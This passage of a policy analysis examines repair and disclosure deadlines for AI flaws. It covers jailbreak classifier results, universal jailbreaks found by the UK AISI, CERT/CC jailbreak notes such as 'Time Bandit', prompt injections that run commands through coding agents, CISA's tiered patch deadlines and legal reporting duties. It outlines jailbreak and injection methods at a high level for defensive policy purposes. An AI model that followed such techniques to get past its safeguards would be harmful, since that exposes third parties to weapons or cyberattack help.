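| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 2 | 226,000 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 5 | 569,000 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
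| Final system, which also monitors the model's internal activity | 1 | 198,000 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system takes far less compute to run than the others, and testers spent more than 1,700 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak. But the number of high-risk jailbreaks found is too small to rank the newer designs. Testers found one in 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the previous design's rate, they would have found one or two, so this result is no evidence of improvement over that design. At the oldest design's rate, they would have found about four.

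The zeros warrant similar caution. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, with substantial effort and automated tools. The fourth system's zero may be partly due to who tested it. The tests also covered only questions about weapons of mass destruction, so they provide little evidence about jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks.

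Anthropic's final system had both fewer refusals and a lower rate of successful attacks than its oldest, which suggests that *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) goes too far in proposing that any attempt to minimise the remaining risk must make a system less useful or less convenient. The tradeoff probably does hold for a vendor with one design and a short deadline. That vendor can make its existing classifier stricter at once, as Anthropic did for Fable 5, though this blocked some harmless coding requests, and then spend the following weeks reducing false alarms. Even a refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million requests.

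A classifier that blocks 99% of attempts with a known technique is also weaker than it sounds. If each attempt succeeds independently with a chance of 1%, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − 0.99^k

If each jailbreak attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success reaches 50% after 69 attempts and 63% after 100. Real attempts are not independent, since a classifier may block the same prompt every time, and the vendor may notice the attacker and close the account. By contrast, correcting the faulty line of code in Flowise would stop every attempt to exploit it.

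### Whether jailbreaks can be eliminated

According to The Decoder, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and it worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify the final version.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026. In documentation quoted in *Policy Pulse*, it disclosed that AISI had again found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, often within hours. Penligent, a security vendor, reports that AISI found them in every round of testing before the launch. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones. As in the classifier research, OpenAI could contain the techniques it knew about but not the whole class.

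An outsider might need longer than a few hours, because AISI had privileged access, which makes weaknesses easier to find. In an earlier collaboration on biological risks, OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models without some of their guardrails, and switched off selected protections so that testers could probe the others.

A repair may not carry over to the next release either. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports automated attacks on three Anthropic models using the same 7,826 harmful requests. An attempt counted as a success if at least four of five AI judges judged the answer harmful. On the two attack types used against all three models, the success rate was 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for the newer Fable 5.1. Franco used a different attacking model against Fable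 5.1, which may account for part of the increase. Still, a vendor should retest old jailbreaks whenever it releases a new model.

Some researchers argue that no vendor will ever eliminate jailbreaks. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), published in a peer-reviewed journal in May 2026, offers a mathematical proof. Vassilev, who works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats guardrails as a "checker", a procedure that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of that statement. He assumes that everything an AI system does is computation, and he first considers an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length.

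Such a system has infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless text. For any number n, the statement "every program that prints x is more than n bits long" is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts x, because only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer and each prints at most one prompt.

Now imagine a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker confirms the statement for some x, and then prints that x. The program's length is about

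log₂ n + c

where c is the fixed length of the search instructions. If n is a million, storing it takes only about 20 bits, so for a large enough n the whole program is shorter than n bits. If it ever printed x, a program of fewer than n bits would have printed x, and the statement that the checker had just confirmed would be false. A reliable checker can therefore never confirm the statement for any x, even though it is true for infinitely many. This is an adaptation of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules cannot prove every mathematical truth.

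Vassilev concludes that some prompts will get past any set of guardrails, but the proof seems to establish less. The checker cannot confirm how short a program could print a forbidden prompt, but a filter can block the prompt without that information. A filter that refused every request would let no jailbreak through, though it would be useless as a product. Real models also limit the length of a prompt, so a complete list of forbidden prompts is possible in principle. Vassilev has a second version of the theorem for this case, but he is more convincing when he makes the practical point that there are too many possible prompts to test with all the resources on Earth.

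*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of impossibility theorems, found that some have implicit assumptions that limit their use. It also concluded that such proofs rule out guarantees of 100% security, but not safeguards that fail very rarely. CNAS gives a simpler reason to expect some failures: a model learns the boundary between acceptable and forbidden requests from examples, and no model generalises perfectly from them.

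Vassilev's proof does not show how to find a jailbreak, and he expects new rules to make attacks harder. In its announcement of the proof, NIST recommends constantly searching for new attacks, making continuous updates, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make finding a jailbreak take more resources than attackers have.

The argument for different deadlines overstates the difference between jailbreaks and software bugs, because it compares fixing one bug with eliminating all jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber points out that the security industry has not eliminated whole classes of software flaw either, and vendors still fix individual flaws to a deadline. A vendor can do the same for a reported jailbreak, provided that both sides count it as fixed once it rarely works.

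### The missing repair dates

Public records give dates for fixes to agents but very few for fixes for jailbreaks. In 2025, CERT/CC published two notes about jailbreaks in the same series it uses for software vulnerabilities. *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) describes "Time Bandit", a jailbreak that confused the model about the historical period of a conversation. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two techniques, one affecting eight services and the other seven.

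| Note | Vendors notified | Published | Time before publication | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time Bandit (VU#733789) | OpenAI on 16 December 2024 | 30 January 2025 | 45 days | "Mitigated", no date |
| Two systemic jailbreaks (VU#667211) | Five vendors on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March, X on 8 April | 25 April 2025 | 50, 38 and 17 days | Services "altered", no date |

CERT/CC published the Time Bandit note exactly 45 days after the report, its standard window, so a jailbreak can at least go through the ordinary process. But neither note gives a repair date, so nobody can compare the repair times with those for Copilot and Cursor. The second note also doesn't make clear who repaired what. CERT/CC writes that various vendors had provided statements and altered their services, but it reproduces only DeepSeek's statement.

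Anyone can confirm that an agent has been repaired by looking up its version number, but a vendor can change a hosted classifier without any visible sign. It may also be unclear what counts as repairing a jailbreak. When CERT/CC tested the Time Bandit jailbreak, ChatGPT removed the prompt for violating its usage policy and then answered it. OpenAI could have cited the removal as evidence that the safeguard worked, and the finder could have cited the answer as evidence that it failed. A repair deadline for a jailbreak therefore needs an agreed test, such as a maximum success rate on a fixed set of variants.

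### Delivering the repair

Users of an installed agent have to install each fix themselves. To get the fix for GhostApproval, users of Amazon's assistant needed version 1.69.0 and users of Cursor needed version 3.0. The earlier harm calculation showed how much damage a known flaw can do while users delay updating.

An installed agent isn't repaired until customers install the patch, which is a reason to give its vendor less time to write one. A vendor that repairs a hosted model can't blame a missed deadline on slow customers, and once the repair works, publication puts fewer people at risk. But if the classifier meant to block a jailbreak still lets through one attempt in a hundred, publishing the technique would give it to many more people who could try it a hundred times.

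How a fix reaches users depends on whether the software runs on the vendor's servers or on users' machines, and both kinds of flaw occur in both places. A vendor can repair an agent on its own servers centrally, just as it would a chatbot. An installed agent often sends its requests to a hosted model, where the vendor may be able to block a known hidden instruction on the first day, while users are still waiting for the patch.

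### Flaws shared by several vendors

The two systemic jailbreaks worked on different companies' models with almost identical wording. The first vendor to finish its repair might want to publish for the credit while the other seven are still exposed. A shared flaw also makes warnings harder to coordinate. CERT/CC told X about the jailbreaks 33 days after it told the first group of vendors, which left X 17 days before the details came out. CERT/CC lists Microsoft's Copilot among the affected services but gives no date for notifying Microsoft.

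Not every jailbreak transfers so easily between models. Franco found that even the three Anthropic models failed on largely different requests. Opus 4.8 was weaker on technical subjects such as writing exploits, while Fable 5.1 was weaker on psychological manipulation. Yet one general attack, an automated search that rewrites a prompt after each refusal, succeeded against all three on about 10% to 12% of the prompts they answered. Finders should therefore test a technique on other models before assuming that it does or doesn't transfer.

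Agent flaws can also affect several vendors at once, as GhostApproval did with six coding assistants from different companies. By 11 July 2026 Amazon, Cursor and Google had fixed the flaw, while Augment and Windsurf were still working on it. Anthropic disputed that it was a vulnerability, but had added a warning about symlinks to its assistant nine days before it received Wiz's report. Whether a shared flaw is a jailbreak or a way to run commands, every affected vendor needs to be told promptly and to coordinate on one publication date.

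### Harm beyond what is already available

Many jailbreaks add little to what an attacker could already do. CERT/CC considered the two systemic jailbreaks it reported "of low severity on their own", and weaker models could reproduce what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5. A jailbreak can also make a model's answers less accurate. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly. Its score fell to 32.3% and 49% under two jailbreaks that broke up the request and disguised the output.

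The difference between those two scores is a reason not to rely on such losses, because an attacker can look for a technique that reduces the model's performance less. Penligent reports that the universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 appeared to preserve the model's performance on public tests of hacking ability, so an attacker with one of them may be able to use nearly all of the model's abilities.

Low added harm can justify putting a particular jailbreak in a slow tier, but not all jailbreaks, because the most important ones give users something they couldn't already get. If nine reports in ten are trivial, the vendor needs to identify the tenth quickly, and a long deadline for the whole category would remove much of the pressure to look for it.

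### Three cases that don't fit

A universal jailbreak that helps with weapons of mass destruction resembles a typical jailbreak in most respects. Its victims are third parties, the vendor can only contain it, and it may affect several companies. A schedule based on the kind of flaw would therefore give it more time than a flaw that lets commands run in an empty sandbox. But the jailbreak could contribute to thousands of deaths, which a later patch could not undo.

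Barton-Cooper reported a case like this in October 2025, when he emailed SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, about a universal jailbreak. He enclosed screenshots, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a highly destructive chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. It is uncertain how much such guidance would help someone without a laboratory or training, and a severity grade should reflect that. But the uncertainty is a poor reason to wait, because a vendor can contain a jailbreak before anyone has settled the question. The measures CNAS lists range from patching the jailbreak to limiting access to verified users or withdrawing the model. Withdrawal is drastic, as it was for Fable 5's customers, but the vendor could start by blocking the subject more broadly for a few days.

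An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the files needed to run it. Anyone can download the files, run the model on their own computer, and leave out any classifier the developer recommends. The developer can release a safer version but can't recall the old one, and the people most likely to keep it are those who want to misuse it. Uncensored copies are already in routine use. Franco ran his attacks with uncensored open-weight models on local hardware so that refusals by the attacking model would not distort the results.

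A repair deadline can't do much here. The developer can correct its next release, and companies that host the current model can add a classifier to their own services, but no user will update an old copy for their own safety, as the programmer might update the out-of-date agent on their laptop. Warnings matter more, because people who might face the consequences, such as the maintainers of software the model can attack, have no repair to wait for. Publication also needs a different rule, because an embargo that lasts until the flaw is repaired would never end, while publishing the technique could help everyone who has a copy.

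In the third case, **a prompt injection ends in code execution**. The attack resembles a jailbreak, since it relies on wording and a classifier would catch only some attempts, but it lets an outsider run commands on a user's machine. If jailbreaks had the longer deadline, the vendor would have an incentive to call the flaw a jailbreak. Vendors already dispute such labels. DeepSeek told CERT/CC that it considered a reported flaw a "traditional jailbreak attack" and not an architectural vulnerability. That may have been accurate, but a vendor should not get more time by winning that argument.

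A single flaw, such as the injection, may also need more than one repair. The vendor can remove a dangerous permission within days, correct the approval step in the next version, and spend months making the model less likely to follow hidden instructions. It should not leave the permission in place while it works on the model.

### Consequences and repairability

The five premises support treating flaws differently, but not setting one deadline for jailbreaks and another for code execution. How soon the vendor must act and warn others should depend on the flaw's possible consequences. The chemical weapons jailbreak therefore belongs in the fastest tier, alongside a flaw that exposes the maintainer's publishing keys. The jailbreak that makes a chatbot swear and the code execution in an empty sandbox can both wait.

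How repairable a flaw is should determine what the vendor has to deliver by the deadline. For a bug in an installed agent, that would be a corrected version. For a jailbreak, it would be a low attack success rate on an agreed test, with an acceptable number of false alarms, and a retest when the next model comes out. A flaw that takes a long time to repair justifies a later deadline for the permanent repair but not for containment, because people are at risk in the meantime. Neither the flaw's consequences nor its repairability is enough on its own to decide when to publish the details.

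Knowing the kind of flaw is still useful on the first day, before anyone has agreed on a severity grade. A vendor can often tell within an hour that a report describes code execution outside a sandbox or a universal jailbreak on a dangerous subject, and can treat either as urgent until someone shows that it is not.

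## Tiered deadlines already in use

Severity determines only some of the tiered deadlines already in use. US agencies must fix a flaw faster if attackers can reach it or are already exploiting it. Anthropic plans to publish severe flaws in other people's software sooner than minor ones, but severity doesn't affect the deadline if a flaw is already under attack. Most legal duties to warn begin only after an attack or serious harm.

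### Repair deadlines for US agencies

The most detailed scheme comes from CISA, which can issue binding operational directives (BODs) to federal civilian agencies. The directives do not bind software vendors, so they cover the last stage of a repair, when an agency installs the patch or takes the machine offline.

BOD 19-02, issued in 2019, set deadlines by severity. Agencies had 15 days to fix critical flaws on internet-facing systems and 30 days to fix high-severity ones. BOD 22-01, issued in 2021, added deadlines for flaws that attackers were known to have used, which CISA began listing in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. Agencies had two weeks to fix a listed flaw, or six months if its CVE identifier dated from before 2021, and CISA could change these periods if the risk was grave.

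CISA's *BOD 22-01* gives the reasons for the catalogue. Attackers had publicly exploited fewer than 4% of all known vulnerabilities, and many of those rated critical had never been used in a real attack. Some of the most damaging attacks combined several flaws with lower scores. An agency that fixed its critical flaws first could spend weeks on ones that nobody was attacking. This is good evidence against basing a repair deadline on a CVSS score alone. Severity still matters, because an attacker who gains full control of a machine can do more damage than one who gains partial control.

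On 10 June 2026 CISA replaced both directives with BOD 26-04. In its announcement, CISA (2026) warned that AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks. Agencies must meet the new deadlines from 7 December 2026, according to FedRAMP (2026), which certifies cloud services for the US government. Cloud providers must follow matching rules from the same day. Late providers can keep their certification until 7 March 2027 if they work under a correction plan.

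### The sixteen combinations in CISA's table

An agency finds its deadline by answering four yes-or-no questions: whether untrusted people can reach the machine over a public network, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether attackers can reliably automate the whole attack, and whether the flaw gives them total rather than partial control. The table below rearranges the sixteen rows in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*.

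| | Not in KEV, partial control | Not in KEV, total control | In KEV, partial control | In KEV, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither exposed nor automatable | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 14 days | 14 days |
| Automatable only | 60 days | 60 days | 14 days | 3 days and forensic triage |
| Exposed only | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and forensic triage |
| Exposed and automatable | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days and forensic triage |

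"Next upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild of the machine, with no limit in days. Forensic triage is a check for signs that an attacker has already broken in.

Published accounts disagree about when the three-day deadline applies. The table requires it whenever at least three of the four conditions hold, as Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026) correctly reports. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* gives an example that meets all four, which a reader could easily mistake for the rule. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) applies the deadline too broadly, to every KEV flaw that allows total control. The deadline for such a flaw is 14 days if the machine is unexposed and attackers can't automate the attack. DePinto and Wang's *How CISA’s BOD 26-04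 changes vulnerability prioritization* reproduces the directive's table, which matches CERT/CC's.

The number of conditions a flaw meets determines its deadline only for the three-day tier. A flaw that meets one condition may get 14 days, 60 days or no fixed deadline, depending on which one. Known exploitation has the most effect, since every flaw in the catalogue has a deadline of 14 days or less. Total control has the least effect and doesn't shorten the deadline on its own.

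The clock starts when CISA lists the flaw or when the agency finds it on one of its machines, whichever comes first, according to the software vendor Automox. An agency that can't tell whether a machine is exposed must assume that it is. The deadline changes if the circumstances do, so an agency can sometimes gain time by disconnecting a machine from the internet. FedRAMP likewise lets a cloud provider meet the deadline by containing a flaw so that attackers can no longer reach it or automate the attack, instead of repairing it fully. This is close to having separate deadlines for containment and permanent repair.

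### Two agent flaws in the table

Langflow, like Flowise, is an open-source program for building AI agents. Its flaw CVE-2026-9198 let an attacker without an account run any command on servers that used the default settings. According to The Hacker News' *CISA Flags Langflow RCE, Tomcat, and N-central Flaws as Actively Exploited* (2026), the developers fixed the flaw in July 2026 and CISA added it to the catalogue on 5 August.

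The flaw evidently gives attackers total control, and they can probably automate the attack because it requires neither a password nor any action by a victim. Before CISA listed the flaw in the catalogue on 5 August, an agency would have had three days under the table to update a Langflow server on the public internet and 60 days to update one on its internal network. After the listing, both servers needed an update within three days and a forensic triage. Automox uses this kind of flaw to illustrate how taking a machine off the internet relaxes the deadline, but it would not have done so here after the listing. CISA set the actual deadline at 7 August, two days after the listing.

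By contrast, the agency could wait until the laptop's next major upgrade to fix the GitHub Copilot flaw, which exposed programmers' laptops to hidden instructions, even though Microsoft rated it Important and CVSS put it in the high band. The flaw met only one of the conditions, because it gave attackers total control. It had no known attacks at publication, CISA judged that attackers couldn't automate attacks, and strangers can't normally connect to a laptop from the internet.

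The table gives this result because it bases exposure on network connections, whereas a hidden instruction arrives in text that the agent itself fetches. An agency could correct for this by treating every agent that reads untrusted text as exposed. CERT/CC's definition of exposure, which covers machines accessible to untrusted entities "regardless of [their] physical or logical location", might just be broad enough to allow this. The Copilot flaw would then have a deadline of 14 days, or three days once attacks began.

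Whether a flaw counts as automatable is also likely to change as attackers adopt AI. The Hacker News describes a campaign in which an attacker let the Chinese model DeepSeek choose targets and run attacks through an agent. When an attempt on an earlier Langflow flaw failed, the agent researched other vulnerabilities. The attacker tried more than 460 targets, some by hand. If agents can do more of this work reliably, more flaws will count as automatable, and the deadline for an exposed, unexploited flaw that gives total control will drop from 14 days to three. FedRAMP tells cloud providers to assume that attackers can automate an attack unless they have evidence to the contrary. According to Automox, CISA has also committed to reviewing the deadlines every year and shortening them if attackers' AI improves.

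### Forensic triage and the size of the top tier

Patching a flaw doesn't remove an attacker who has already exploited it. Help Net Security's *CISA to federal agencies* (2026) describes a case in which attackers had combined three flaws in Ivanti Connect Secure, which gives staff remote access to their employer's network, and were stealing passwords. On Friday 30 October, CISA added two of the flaws to its catalogue. Agencies had to fix one by Monday and look for signs of a break-in, and they had until 13 November to fix the other. The attackers had evaded Ivanti's tool for detecting tampering, so a clean result did not prove that a machine was safe.

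The order of the work matters because restarting a machine can destroy evidence in its memory. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* summarises the schedule CISA recommends. Within two hours of a listing, an agency decides whether it needs a triage. It collects evidence and then installs the patch within 24 hours, analyses the evidence by hour 48, and finishes a report by hour 72. The same order would suit a code execution flaw in an AI agent.

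Few teams could work like this every day, so the scheme depends on keeping the top tier small. CISA tested the table on one large agency's vulnerabilities. Federal News Network reported that about 1% needed a repair within three days and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. That is a much better spread than in OWASP's worked examples for agents, which were all rated high or critical. But CISA has not named the agency, and others may have more exposed machines. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's KEV section, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent.

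Missing ratings could also slow agencies down. Garrity reports in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that CISA had answered the automation and control questions for only 45.8% of CVEs when the directive came out. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells ratings for the rest. An agency without these ratings has to answer both questions itself to determine its deadline, unless it assumes the worst answers for unrated flaws.

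### Repair deadlines for jailbreaks

The directive is of little use for jailbreaks. CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue only if the flaw has a CVE identifier, there is reliable evidence of exploitation, and a clear remedy exists, such as a vendor's update. A jailbreak of a hosted chatbot usually has no CVE identifier and no fix that the agencies can install. The directive also sets no deadline for vendors.

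Anthropic has promised to begin mitigating the most serious jailbreaks immediately, and it is setting up a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

Anthropic's promise sets a deadline for starting work but not for finishing it, and it states no period for less serious jailbreaks. The deadline also starts later than CISA's, which gives agencies three days from the listing or the discovery. Anthropic's starts only once the company has confirmed the severity, which can be the slowest step. A round-the-clock team should keep reports from sitting unread over a weekend, which SpaceXAI's automated reply suggests may happen elsewhere. It won't help much if the vendor and the finder then spend a week arguing about capability gain. Treating credible reports as urgent from the first day would avoid that delay but cause some unnecessary refusals.

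### Publication deadlines at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* varies the disclosure deadline by severity. The policy covers flaws Anthropic finds in open-source software, and in closed-source software it has permission to test. It would cover a flaw Claude discovered in Langflow, but not an outsider's report of a jailbreak in Claude. The severity-based deadlines apply to flaws reported from 1 January 2027, and Anthropic's previous 90-day deadline applies to earlier reports.

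| Flaw | Target for disclosure | Extension on request |
|---|---|---|
| Critical or High | 30 days, or when the patch comes out if that is sooner | 14 days |
| All others | 45 days, or when the patch comes out if that is sooner | 14 days |
| Under active attack | 7 days | 7 days |

Vendors can get an extension only if they are making progress on a repair. Anthropic may also change the dates if a repair is exceptionally complex. If a flaw affects many projects, Anthropic aims to give every maintainer the information they need before it publishes. If a maintainer hasn't replied within 15 days, Anthropic takes the report to an outside coordinator and publishes when the original period ends. It generally accepts the maintainer's severity rating, but if there is credible evidence of an attack, the seven-day target applies whatever the rating.

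Once a patch exists, Anthropic generally waits another 30 days before it publishes full technical details. If a vendor patches a critical flaw 10 days after Anthropic reports it, Anthropic can announce the flaw that day but keeps the full details private until about day 40. If the vendor has no patch by day 30 and no extension, Anthropic aims to share details "publicly with defenders" at that point. Attackers can read those details too, and how much they gain depends largely on how much Anthropic includes in that first notice.

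This two-stage arrangement fits the earlier harm calculation better than a single severity-based date would. Before the patch, the shorter period for severe flaws puts pressure on the vendor. After the patch, the wait is the same for every severity and is based on the time users need to protect themselves, so Anthropic may lengthen it if the update is hard to install or the software is very widely used.

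An earlier flaw in Langflow shows why full details are worth withholding. Langflow's developers published a very detailed advisory on 17 March 2026, and the security firm Sysdig saw the first attempts to use the flaw within 20 hours. No attack code was public at the time, so the attackers probably built their own from the advisory, according to Help Net Security's *CISA sounds alarm on Langflow RCE, Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026). Help Net Security considers it less likely that they found the flaw the way its discoverer did, by studying the fix for a previous Langflow flaw.

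OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets conditions for publication instead of deadlines. OpenAI keeps reports about other people's software private until the vendor agrees to publication. It may publish without consent if there is credible evidence of an attack, if it can't reach the vendor, if the vendor hasn't acted diligently, or if publication is essential to protect people. It may also publish after a serious disagreement about severity. This suits complex flaws but makes it harder for the vendor to plan, because there is no fixed date and OpenAI decides what counts as "appropriate diligence".

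Both policies allow earlier publication when there is evidence of an attack, as do Project Zero and CERT/CC. Secrecy protects fewer people once attackers know about the flaw, but this is a weaker reason to publish early when only one group has the technique, since publication will give it to other attackers.

### Legal duties to warn

Laws in Europe and the United States set deadlines for telling the authorities, and most of these are counted in hours or days.

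| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | The manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available | 11 September 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk AI system causes death or other serious harm, disrupts critical infrastructure, or breaches fundamental rights | 15 days in general, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | With the high-risk rules, on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 depending on the system |
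| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | One of the most capable models is involved in a serious incident | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The legal duty behind it since 2 August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | A developer of frontier models discovers a "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
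| New York's RAISE Act | A developer of frontier models learns of a similar incident | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

The code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they meet the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Its deadlines apply to the first report, which the company must follow with updates.

A jailbreak without known harm would trigger none of these deadlines. California's definition covers the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control if someone is killed or injured, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. It also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. That case requires no injury, but it has little to do with an outsider's prompt. New York's act, after amendments in 2026, largely follows California's definitions. These laws would therefore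 not require anyone to report the chemical weapons jailbreak that Barton-Cooper reported to SpaceXAI to any authority until somebody had used it to cause harm.

The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest, because its reporting duty requires an attack but no injury. But it was written with conventional software in mind, and it is doubtful whether a user who jailbreaks a chatbot through his own account is exploiting a vulnerability as the Act defines it. The Act covers products, such as a coding agent installed on a laptop, and may not cover a chatbot offered only as a website. Good-faith research doesn't count as exploitation, so a jailbreak or code execution flaw that only a researcher has used doesn't trigger the duty.

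Reporting duties differ for the two kinds of flaw once criminals start using them. If attackers use a coding agent to run commands on programmers' machines, the manufacturer must send its first warning within 24 hours, even if nobody yet knows what the attackers took, and must also inform the affected users. But a vendor may have no legal duty to tell anyone that criminals are using a jailbreak to plan attacks until those attacks succeed. This difference is hard to justify by consequences, because the authorities could do more with a warning about a dangerous jailbreak before its first victim than after.

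Anthropic has promised to quickly notify "appropriate government counterparts" of significant jailbreaks, which would partly fill this gap. It has not specified a deadline in hours or days, and other vendors have no obligation to give such notice.

### Whether the deadlines work

When CISA officials introduced the new directive, they cited Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*. According to the figures CyberScoop quotes, organisations fully repaired only 26% of the vulnerabilities in the KEV catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time for a full repair rose to 43 days. That median presumably covers only completed repairs. If so, with about three-quarters of the vulnerabilities not fully repaired, the typical one stayed open for longer than 43 days.

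These figures can't show that the two-week deadline failed. BOD 22-01 bound only federal civilian agencies, while Verizon's figures cover organisations in general, most of which were free to ignore it. The share could also have fallen because the catalogue grew faster than the teams working through it, even if no team became slower. The figures do show that a public list of dangerous flaws isn't enough to get them repaired. The old catalogue wasn't much of a test of tiered deadlines, since nearly every recent flaw in it had the same two weeks.

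A fair test would compare federal agencies with similar organisations outside the directive, before and after it took effect. The evidence about agencies is thinner. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that agencies had to report progress under BOD 22-01 but faced no penalty for missing a deadline. *AI-Driven Cyber Threats Push Federal Agencies Toward Faster Vulnerability Patching* (Smith, 2026) reports Beardsley as saying that agencies historically did better with slightly longer deadlines, because very short ones overwhelmed staff and made it harder to put the worst flaws first.

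Beardsley gave no figures, but he was in a good position to know. He was also describing a time when CISA sometimes set unusually short deadlines without explaining them. He told his LinkedIn readers that the new directive at least makes the reasons clear, though he remains "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies can meet a three-day deadline. His observation suggests that each flaw added to the top tier makes the others there less likely to be repaired promptly, but it doesn't rule out short deadlines. If agencies publish their repair times after December 2026, researchers could compare flaws that narrowly qualified for the three-day deadline with similar ones that got 14 days.

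Even full compliance would leave many users unprotected for a time. According to CISA's figures in BOD 22-01, now several years old, attacks on exploited vulnerabilities began on the day of disclosure in 42% of cases, within two days in 50%, and within 28 days in 75%. An agency that always took exactly three days to fix a flaw would therefore be too late for the first attacks on at least half of these vulnerabilities, though it would still avoid most of the later attacks.

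Attackers exploited the March 2026 Langflow flaw in less than a day, but under the old directive CISA gave agencies until 8 April to fix it, 22 days after the advisory. Under the new table, an agency that found the flaw on an exposed server on 17 March would have had until 20 March, whether or not CISA had confirmed an attack. An agency that patched on the deadline would have been open to attack for about two days instead of three weeks.

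## Who receives the report and who sets the grade

A deadline that runs from the day of the report never starts if the finder has nowhere to send the report. If the vendor accepts the report but also decides how severe the flaw is, it in effect chooses its own deadline. Ordinary software has both problems too, but people who find flaws in it can usually turn to a public scoring system and an outside coordinator. Someone who finds a jailbreak often has to accept whatever channel and severity grade the vendor offers.

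### What vendors' policies covered in 2025

In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies. Many firms call themselves AI companies with little basis, so the researchers took their sample from lists of AI products kept by the market research firm Gartner. They searched company websites, the wider web, and platforms that host bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. They recorded which kinds of AI flaw each policy accepted or excluded.

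They found no channel at all at 96 of the companies (36%), not even a security contact address. Another 40% ran bug bounties, 16% had programmes that accepted reports without paying for them, and the rest offered little more than an e-mail address. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws. Among companies that make the underlying models, 48% mentioned AI flaws and only 8% lacked a channel.

The table shows how often the policies put some common types of flaw in or out of scope.

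| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

Prompt injection was in scope in 71% of the few policies that mention it, and jailbreaking was in scope in 27% of the few that mention it. Only three of the 264 companies explicitly accepted jailbreaks.

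A policy that doesn't mention AI can still cover a flaw in an agent. Cursor's policy didn't mention AI, but the company fixed a flaw that let a prompt injection run commands. Vendors were most willing to accept reports that described a flaw by the security boundary it breaks. The programmer whose coding agent opened the calculator could report that a stranger can run commands on her machine, and explain the prompt injection in the details. Someone who finds a jailbreak can't describe it this way, because the user doesn't break into anything.

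Policies that mentioned AI were more likely than others to commit to response times (65% against 31%) and to offer a safe harbour (67% against 18%), which is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. But Gleave and Barton-Cooper warn that a safe harbour may not protect jailbreak research if the programme excludes jailbreaks, and that asking a model for harmful answers already breaks developers' usage policies.

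Piao and colleagues also found 33 bug bounties with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 of which used the same severity tiers and payments as for other flaws. Most of these vendors evidently thought one scale was enough to decide what to pay, though a reward schedule doesn't set a deadline. The data end in August 2025, before Anthropic or the Frontier Model Forum published a scale for jailbreaks.

### Channels at five large developers

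In August 2026, Gleave and Barton-Cooper wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. The table combines their account with Anthropic's documents.

| Developer | Where a jailbreak report can go | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bug bounty for jailbreaks that help with weapons of mass destruction | The finder must be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement |
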